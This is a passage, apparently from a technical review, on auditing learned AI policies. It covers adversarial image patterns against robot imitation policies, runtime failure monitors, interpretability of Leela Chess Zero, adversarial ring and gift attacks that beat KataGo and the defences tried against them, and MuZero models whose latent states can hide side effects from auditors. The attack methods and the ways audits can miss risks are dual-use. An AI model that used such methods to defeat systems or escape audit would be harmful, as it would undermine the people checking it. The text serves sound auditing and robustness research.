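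Diffusion Policy's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers made the pattern. Random patterns of the same size left the rate between 0.96 and 1.00 on all three tasks, so an auditor who tried only random noise would have found almost nothing wrong. Patterns made for a separately trained copy reduced the rate to 0.97 on the cube, 0.12 on the nut and 0 on the can.

Kalra and colleagues conjecture that randomness in the choice of action protects the implicit methods. Randomness can reduce sensitivity in a limited sense. In the obstacle example, suppose x is 0.01 and an altered image makes the robot perceive −0.01. An exact search switches from right to left every time. A robot that samples from exp(−E) goes right in about 50.5% of runs before the change and 49.5% after. Its average behaviour barely changes, but it was already going the wrong way about half the time. IBC's result on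 the cube could reflect a similar trade-off, since its success rate was the lowest with normal images and fell the least with altered ones.

Randomness can also make the test understate a robot's sensitivity. The pattern for IBC was designed to increase the training loss, which compares the demonstrator's action with random negatives. The robot chooses its action through a separate search, so a pattern can raise the loss without greatly changing which action has the lowest energy. A pattern designed to change the chosen action might reduce success further. IBC's 0.69 is therefore an upper estimate of its success under the worst pattern of that size.

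Kalra and colleagues think the same distortion enters every denoising step in Diffusion Policy and pushes the result in a consistent direction, so the fresh noise doesn't cancel it. That would fit the collapse on the two harder tasks.

An auditor can control the random seed to check whether randomness makes a policy less sensitive to an altered image or only hides its sensitivity. The first test runs the policy on the normal and the altered image with the same seed and measures how far the action moves. The second repeats this with many seeds and compares the two distributions of actions. If each action moves a long way but the distributions are almost the same, randomness has made the average behaviour less sensitive. If the distributions differ as well, a few runs with different seeds could have hidden a real weakness. For a diffusion policy, the standard form of DDIM adds no fresh noise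 during sampling, so only the starting noise is random.

### Warnings while the robot is running

A runtime monitor checks a policy in operation and raises an alarm if it predicts a failure. The humanoid of Ye and colleagues has a built-in monitor that estimates F for each available controller fifty times a second. If the estimate for the current controller stays below 0.9 for a set number of consecutive readings, the robot switches to the best alternative that reaches 0.9. If none does, it uses the controller with the highest estimate. The selection rule has no option to stop, so an auditor should find out what the robot does when every controller is likely to fail.

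Frequent checks make false alarms a problem. Suppose a monitor wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of readings and the errors are independent. In a 20-second run with 1,000 readings, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces the chance to about 10%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a robot's situation changes little in a fiftieth of a second, so a monitor that is wrong once will probably be wrong again at the next reading.

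The failure rate also matters. If 5% of runs fail, and a monitor detects 90% of those but also interrupts 10% of the good ones, 1,000 runs produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate and the failure rate in the same conditions.

Engineers who have only demonstrations can't train a monitor on failures in this way. They could instead measure how much successive plans disagree. A diffusion policy predicts more steps than it executes, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. A large difference where they overlap could mean that the robot has lost track of the task, or only that it has switched from one good route to another.

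Another possible signal is the distance from the current situation to the nearest one in the demonstrations. It would be especially informative for a policy that works much like a lookup table, finding the most similar demonstration and repeating its action. Florence and colleagues found some of this behaviour in IBC. When they trained small implicit models on random numbers, which contain no pattern to learn, the models mostly returned the answer from the nearest training example.

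They also tested a literal lookup table. On a simulated task in which a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 1,908, compared with 2,141 for regression and 2,586 for IBC. On simulated block pushing, it succeeded in 4% of attempts, while IBC succeeded in all of them. A high score on the pen task is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned anything beyond its examples, but IBC must have done so to push the blocks.

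An auditor can run the same check on any imitation policy by comparing its actions with those in the nearest demonstrations. If they nearly always match, the demonstrations are the best guide to what the robot will do, and it is sensible to raise an alarm at a large distance from them. This alarm is less reliable for a robot that searches for its plans, because novelty scores can fail on optimised plans, as happens with some latent world models.

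## Leela Chess Zero: reading the networks and the search tree

A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, so an engine can list them all, as ACAS Xu lists its five advisories. Scoring them is harder because a move's value depends on the moves that could follow it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, scores moves by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine built the same way. Researchers have studied the networks of both programs closely, and an auditor can also record the search behind each move.

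### How the engine picks a move

Leela's network takes in a position and returns a policy prior, which is a probability for each legal move. It also estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the chance of winning minus the chance of losing as the position's value, so values run from −1 to 1.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the search rule. Each iteration starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

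Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average value of everything the search has evaluated below the move, P is the move's prior, and c sets how much weight the prior gets. "Visits" is the number of times the search has tried this move, and "total visits" is the sum over all moves in the same position. When an iteration reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The engine then adds the value to the averages along the path, flipping its sign at each level because the players alternate. Checkmates and draws by rule get exact values without the network. When the search budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

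Suppose there are two legal moves. A is a quiet move with a prior of 0.8, and B is a sacrifice with a prior of 0.2. Every position the search evaluates after A has a value of 0.1, and every position after B has a value of 0.5. Assume c is 1, an untried move has a Q of 0, and the first iteration goes to A.

| Iterations completed | Score of A | Score of B | Next move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
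| 4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | A |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.74 | B |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.61 | B |

With a budget of five iterations, the engine plays A without having tried B. After 11 iterations, B has six visits and A has five, so the engine plays B. The result also depends on the order of the evaluations. If the first position after B had a value of −0.5, perhaps because the sacrificed piece was gone and the attack had not yet begun, the search would not return to B until its 52nd iteration.

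The prior is an explicit policy because the network outputs it directly. The engine chooses its move by search, unless the budget is a single position, in which case it plays the prior's top move. The search usually favors the same moves as the prior because training adjusts the prior to match the visit counts of earlier searches. An auditor who reads only the network learns the prior that the search starts from, but has to run the search to find out which move it selects.

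### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether AlphaZero's network contains concepts that chess players use. They took some concepts from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with separate hand-written formulas for things like king safety and mobility, and defined another 116 themselves. For each concept they trained a probe, a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations in one layer, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games for training and 30,000 others for testing.

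A probe on the tenth layer of a well-trained network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, with greater accuracy in later layers. As controls, the researchers trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers in place of concepts.

In all 12 of the probe's extreme errors where it rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in the middle of an exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the capture. An auditor's findings about a network therefore depend partly on the search it was trained with.

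McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation. A probe for "can capture the queen" might detect something that usually accompanies such a capture. Even if it detects the concept itself, the network might not use that concept when rating moves. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

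Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people don't already have names for. They used the search tree to find them. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

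at each step, where z⁺ holds the network's activations for a position on the preferred line and z⁻ those for a position on a rejected one. A concept that is more present along the preferred line satisfies this. For concepts that the preferred line avoids, they reversed the inequality.

Many such vectors fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could describe them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

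The team also tested vectors for known strategic themes by pushing the network's activations towards each one, using 100 puzzles per theme. The network then solved more of that theme's puzzles, and the improvement was greatest for vectors that had done well on held-out positions. This is good evidence that the method can find directions the network uses, but the themes came from a human test suite, and the researchers didn't report the same test for the new concepts.

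Instead, they tried teaching the new concepts to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Three of them had 12 puzzles per test and the fourth had 16, so the combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52, and the smallest individual gain was one puzzle.

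An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have learned to anticipate AlphaZero's style in general. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have ruled this out. Schut and colleagues ran that control on the student networks, which learned much less from random positions, but they did not run it on the grandmasters.

### Look-ahead inside a single pass

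Leela's network plays well even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, and investigates whether it considers future moves internally. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores on the square where a future move will land.

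They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. The main experiment was an intervention known as activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the puzzle, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations on one square in one layer with the saved ones.
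4. Measure how much the log-odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fall.

The third move is the solver's second, counting each player's turn as one move. Patching its landing square in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that had been changed, lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.55.

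To trace how the information travels, a second intervention targeted one attention head, a component that copies information between squares. This head often links the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one link to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that identified the third move with 92% accuracy. The probe result alone shows only that the move can be read from the activations, but the interventions show that the network's choice depends on what it stores about that move. Neither result measures how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because the puzzles were hard positions that it had already solved.

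Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using 2,200 puzzles for the longest lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had some effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved, and very weak when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. For the seventh move, a probe had low accuracy, though higher than on an untrained network. Seven moves is therefore near the limit of the look-ahead anyone has detected, and the finding holds only for some kinds of position.

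Cruz also studied another 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation.

### When the network finds the right move and then drops it

Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't establish that the network will act on it. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's policy output to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final layer chose a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them.

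The look-ahead still worked. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after its chosen move. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

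Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They computed the direction in the activations that made the network favour moves reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way after layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random directions helped much less.

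The intervention supports their explanation, but with it the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those solutions can't be earlier answers restored by weakening a bias against sacrifices, because no layer had found them. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a general push towards aggression may have helped with some of the recovered puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues say they haven't worked out exactly how the network implements the preference.

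*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar failure in another Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers replaced each layer with an approximation made of many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time, and suppressed features one by one to see which affected each move. They traced the low probability of the checkmate to features that gave too much weight to what one of White's pawns was defending. This is a detailed account of a single position, and showing how common the fault is would require many more.

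Search can correct such mistakes, because a single visit to the checkmating move would give the engine the exact value of a win. Sandmann and colleagues measured the effect of search on their own puzzles and also tested a version of Leela that took its prior from the second-to-last layer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which each version played the correct first move, by the number of positions it was allowed to search.

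| Puzzles | Prior taken from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | last layer | 0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Forgotten | second-to-last layer | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Solved | last layer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Solved | second-to-last layer | 76.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

The first row has a zero because the researchers chose puzzles that the network got wrong. When it searched eight positions, the engine found more than half of the solutions, much as the search in the earlier example found move B despite its low prior. An auditor who examined only the network would therefore greatly overestimate how often Leela makes this mistake at normal budgets. The bias would still matter in very fast games or on weak hardware.

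### Explaining the search tree

The tree contains every position the search evaluated, with its prior, visit count and average value. These are real chess positions, because the rules determine what each move leads to, whereas MuZero searches over a learned model. An auditor with the complete record can be certain which calculation led to the move.

The search record is too long for a person to read. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, and at that rate 40 moves by one side take 32,000 simulations. The record also doesn't include the chess reasons for a change in a move's value. It may show that a move's average value fell after the 300th visit, but the auditor has to work out what the opponent was threatening.

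Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, generate short explanations from statistics that some versions of MCTS keep anyway. Their program works in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games, and needs no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. It draws on several enhancements:

- Score bounds record the best and worst result still possible after each move, so the program can report a proven win or loss.
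- MAST stores the average result of a move in all simulations, whatever the position.
- NST does the same for short sequences, such as a move and the reply to it.
- GRAVE uses the results of simulations in which the move came later, as well as those in which it came first.

In one example from the board game Breakthrough, the search gave 5,146 of its 7,351 iterations to a move with a worse MAST score than several others. But as a reply to the opponent's last move, it had by far the highest NST score. The explanation includes both facts, so a player can see that the move is usually poor but suits this position.

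The program fills in templates with numbers from the tree, so the numbers should be right, but the reasons it gives may be wrong. In a Gomoku example, it reports that 95 moves had a higher estimated chance of winning than the chosen one. The best of these was 45.09 percentage points higher, which puts that move's chance at exactly 100%. The program gives that move's slightly lower GRAVE score as the reason for the choice. A win rate of exactly 100% suggests that the search had tried the move only a handful of times, which may be a better reason to distrust it, but the explanation doesn't include its visit count. Kowalski and colleagues present only examples and don't test whether the reasons are correct.

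*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model, Llama 3.3. A user asks a question such as "Why did the agent choose Left?", and the model identifies the state and action and writes an answer from the recorded statistics. If the search barely explored that action, the system first runs more simulations from that point. This helps auditors, who will often ask about such actions. However, the extra simulations show what the search would have found, and they played no part in the original decision.

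The system answered 21 test questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The model identified the right action in 15 questions and the right state in 20. The answers were also checked for mentions of key evidence, such as the chosen action and its risk, and 15 of the 21 mentioned all of it.

An answer can pass that check and still be wrong. In the sample answer that Lu and colleagues print, the risk of moving down is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. Lower risk is part of the answer's explanation for choosing Left, which has a risk of 58.4%, but moving down would have been safer if 34.1% were correct.

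Software could catch that error by comparing each number in an answer with the record. Checking a stated reason requires intervening on the search, which is easy because engineers wrote the rule. In the earlier example with 11 iterations, suppose an explanation attributes the choice of move B to its high value. If the auditor sets every value after B to 0.1 and reruns the search, the engine plays A. If the auditor instead makes the two priors equal, it still plays B. The explanation passes both tests, and one that attributed the choice to B's prior would fail. Neither Kowalski and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues ran such tests.

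Leela adds random noise to the priors in its training searches but not in normal play. The training searches would be harder to replay because, as Sandmann and colleagues note, the engine has no seed for the noise.

### Connecting the network to the tree

To explain a move fully, an auditor needs to study both the network and the search tree. Studies of the network help explain where the prior and the values come from, and the tree shows how one search used them. For instance, the tree might show that the engine rejected a sacrifice because one position after it had a low value, and a study of the network might show that the value was low because the network gave too much weight to king safety.

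Schut and colleagues took a partial step by using the search tree to choose which lines to contrast. Poupart (2024) tried something similar with Leela in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, training a network to separate the features that a good and a bad line share from those that differ. The results were weak. A classifier that used the features to tell good lines from bad ones reached an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of about 0.58, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing if the two kinds were equally common. The features meant to capture the difference did only slightly better than the shared ones.

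Sandmann and colleagues come closest. They changed a known part of the network by taking the prior from the second-to-last layer, and measured the effect on the move the engine played after a search. But they didn't follow the change through the search tree, and they applied their safety intervention only to the network without search.

None of these studies changes one concept in the network at every position of a search and then traces how the priors, values and visit counts shift until the search selects a different move. The experiment looks feasible because Leela's code and networks are public and a search of 800 positions is small. It would be most valuable where extra search doesn't correct the network's errors, as has happened with Go engines facing adversarial opponents.

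## KataGo: what adversarial opponents found

In chess puzzles, searching a few hundred positions corrects most of the mistakes in Leela's network. KataGo, an open-source Go engine with the same basic design, has had a weakness that persisted even when it searched ten million positions per move. In ordinary games, KataGo is far stronger than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start. People in the Go world had said that winning one game would be a success, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子*, 2026).

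Ordinary play had given little sign of the weakness. The 2022 version that researchers attacked had learned from about 57 million games against itself, and Go players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019. The researchers found the weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

### Training against a frozen engine

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, let their attacker query KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights, which stayed fixed throughout. In the games themselves, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Training worked as follows:

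1. A small network with random initial weights plays against KataGo.
2. It chooses its moves by tree search. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search samples a move from KataGo's own policy prior.
3. The network learns only from the attacker's turns, because its purpose is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo or one with a larger search budget, up to 131,072 positions per move.

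The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Searching 32 positions per move was enough for KataGo to defeat this trick. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost every game. They trained a second attacker the same way against this protected version, and it learned a very different attack that also worked against deep searches. Training the second attacker took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

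### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as a human amateur would, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring and the game.

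David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the information could circle repeatedly, so the network would count the same points several times and rate the group as very safe.

Wang and colleagues compared how KataGo processed pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The change completed or broke a ring of stones but didn't affect which groups could survive. KataGo's evaluations of the two positions often differed dramatically, and a few channels in the network's 26th layer differed across the whole board. These channels didn't stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken. The researchers didn't alter the channels to see whether the evaluation changed, so they showed only a correlation between the two.

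The attacker is otherwise a poor player that ranked at about novice level on a public Go server and lost to a novice on the research team. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the same server. The expert also beat KataGo searching 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other engines. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves, and an auditor can explain it in terms that players can test.

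### How far search repairs the fault

The table shows how often the second attacker beat the 2022 version of KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each row covers only 50 games.

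These win rates also depend on the attacker's mistakes. Its search assumed that KataGo would play without searching, and this assumption became less accurate as KataGo's search budget grew. At a budget of one million positions, the attacker lost nine games, but it had been winning five of them. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. Winning those games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. More search might also make KataGo less likely to form a ring, without improving its judgement of rings.

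To isolate KataGo's judgement, the expert chose ten games that it had lost while searching 1,600 positions per move, and found the last position in each game from which it could still have won. The researchers then reran its search with more positions per move.

| Positions searched | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning move ranked first, out of 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

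Every column uses the same network, so the network's own evaluations are as wrong when the engine searches 500,000 positions as when it searches 1,600. In eight cases, the larger search still produced the right decision. An auditor should therefore report both whether the network misjudges a position and how much search the engine needs to play it correctly.

Those ten games came from an earlier attacker, trained only against budgets of up to 256 positions. The final attacker trained against much larger budgets and set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million positions per move, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by the earlier attacker. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo lost at one million positions per move and let it search a billion, but it still chose a losing move in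 all five.

Search can correct the network because, as in chess, the tree follows the exact rules of the game. If a line of play in the tree reaches the capture, the ring is off the board and the network can no longer misjudge it. But the search has to reach the capture even though the network rates the earlier positions as safe.

Suppose the search spends a fifth of its visits at each turn on the move that leads to the capture. Reaching a capture six moves away then takes about 5⁶, or 16,000, visits. A capture eight moves away takes about 390,000, and one 13 moves away takes more than a billion. The attacker can therefore lengthen its trap by a few moves and force KataGo to search many times as many positions.

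One correct evaluation barely changes a move's average score. If 1,000 evaluations after a move average 0.98 and the next one is −1, the average falls only to 0.978. The search has to return to the capture many times before its preferred move changes. This slow correction also depends on having the game's exact rules. Some robots plan with learned models instead, and they do worse with more search.

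### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new network that used search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks trained this way, along with two other defences. The table's last column compares the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attackers it was built from, with the compute used to train the defender.

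| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo searched | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | new ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | new ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 network | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
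| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | new attacker's ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

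In February 2024, the developers added gift positions and new ring positions to KataGo's training. Against the May network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games, and the new ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% with a search of 4,096 positions. However, retraining an older attacker produced a larger ring that worked, using less than 1% of the computing used to train the May network.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker, and the rest were against itself. Each new version usually beat the attackers it had already met if it could search at least 16 positions. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions then found another ring attack. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions but only 4% when KataGo searched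 4,096, so the repeated training gave some protection. The training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, and the final network lost 66% of its games against the network it started from.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, which fitted Wu's explanation of the fault, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch and estimated that it reached the level of top human players when searching 32,768 positions per move. It still lost 78% of games to a ring attack when searching twice as many.

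The attacker's share of 467% overstates the computing this attack needed, because the transformer had relatively little training and most of the attacker's computing had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Retraining that attacker took less computing than training the transformer. The result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability, though a much deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests networks that mix convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that this design was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

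### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that month. The developers have since released transformer networks, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei, in *Transformers are here* (2026), reports that these misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would handle an opponent trained to exploit them. The earlier transformer's failure is a good reason to run that test, although differences in size and training could change the result.

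Shin's 2026 victory doesn't settle the question either, because in the deciding game Shin avoided fights and secured territory, with no reported use of a ring attack. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of such engines.

### What a failed attack can establish

Anyone can replay a game that KataGo lost and check that it threw away a winning position. A failed attack is much weaker evidence. If an attacker wins none of 400 games, an auditor can be 95% confident that the attacker's true win rate under those conditions is below about 0.75%. This limit applies only to the attacker tested. An auditor could have calculated it for the original attacker against the May 2023 network, but the retrained attacker went on to win 47% of its games against the same network.

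An auditor can make a failed attack more informative by reporting how much computing went into it. Tseng and colleagues use the computing needed to train a winning attacker as one measure of robustness. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that amount, because someone may find an attack that needs less. The two attacks on the network trained for nine rounds gave very different estimates. One attacker took 26% of the defender's computing and the other took 5%, although the second worked only at small search budgets.

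Proving that no opponent can win requires a different method. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* describes solvers that build a solution tree, which contains a successful answer to every relevant reply by the opponent. They leave out moves in parts of the board that can't affect the result. The study analyses 83 solved problems on full-size boards, most of them far simpler than a whole game, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. An auditor could use such a solver to establish the right answer in small ring positions and compare it with KataGo's move, but agreement there would not prove that KataGo was safe from rings elsewhere.

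## MuZero: a learned model that need not match the world

Leela and KataGo search real board positions, using the exact rules of their games. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without those rules, using a model it learns from its own play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record for the average score on 57 Atari video games. An auditor can still record the whole search tree, but its nodes are vectors of numbers, and MuZero's training does not require those vectors to describe the game.

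### Three functions

MuZero consists of three learned functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a latent state.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy prior and a value.

The search works much like Leela's, except that it calls the dynamics function where Leela applies the rules of chess. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

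During training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the latent state at its start, and applies the dynamics function five times with the actions the agent actually took. It then compares the predicted rewards, values and priors with their targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The prior target is the search's visit counts, as in Leela.

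The loss is the sum of these three errors and a penalty on large weights. It has no term that compares a predicted latent state with the one the representation function computes from the real observation at that step. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) describes this as learning the latent dynamics implicitly.

MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, so it never plays an illegal move. But the lines it considers can contain illegal moves and continue after the game has ended.

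### Equal values, different worlds

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when two models are interchangeable for planning. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v is

(T v)(s) = the average of r + γ v(s′)

where r is the reward for the action that π takes in s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pair. The larger the two sets, the fewer models qualify, and with all policies and all functions only a perfect model is left.

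Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax this by requiring only that a model give each policy its correct value, meaning its total discounted reward. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when the requirement covers every policy. They prove that any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the real environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard.

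Suppose a robot can reach its charger in two moves, through either the hall or the kitchen. Its only reward is 1 on arrival, and γ is 0.9. Going through the hall knocks over a vase.

| Route | Value in an accurate model | Value in a second model | Vase in the accurate model | Vase in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.9 | 0.9 | broken | intact |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | intact | intact |

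The second model predicts every value correctly even though it is wrong about the vase, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a model can assign any dynamics to features that don't affect the values without making planning worse. An auditor who decoded the vase from the second model's predictions would conclude that the hall route was harmless. A third model might leave the vase out of its latent state, in which case the auditor couldn't decode it at all.

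Let v be 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. A stricter requirement, that the model also predict v correctly, would rule out the second model. For the move into the hall, the update is 0.9 × 0 = 0 in the accurate model and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the second, so training with this requirement would penalise the second model. However, engineers would have to know before training which features an auditor will want to read.

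Risks can disappear in the same way. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns one next state, ideally with a value of 5. The average is right, but an auditor who searches the tree for the bad outcome won't find it.

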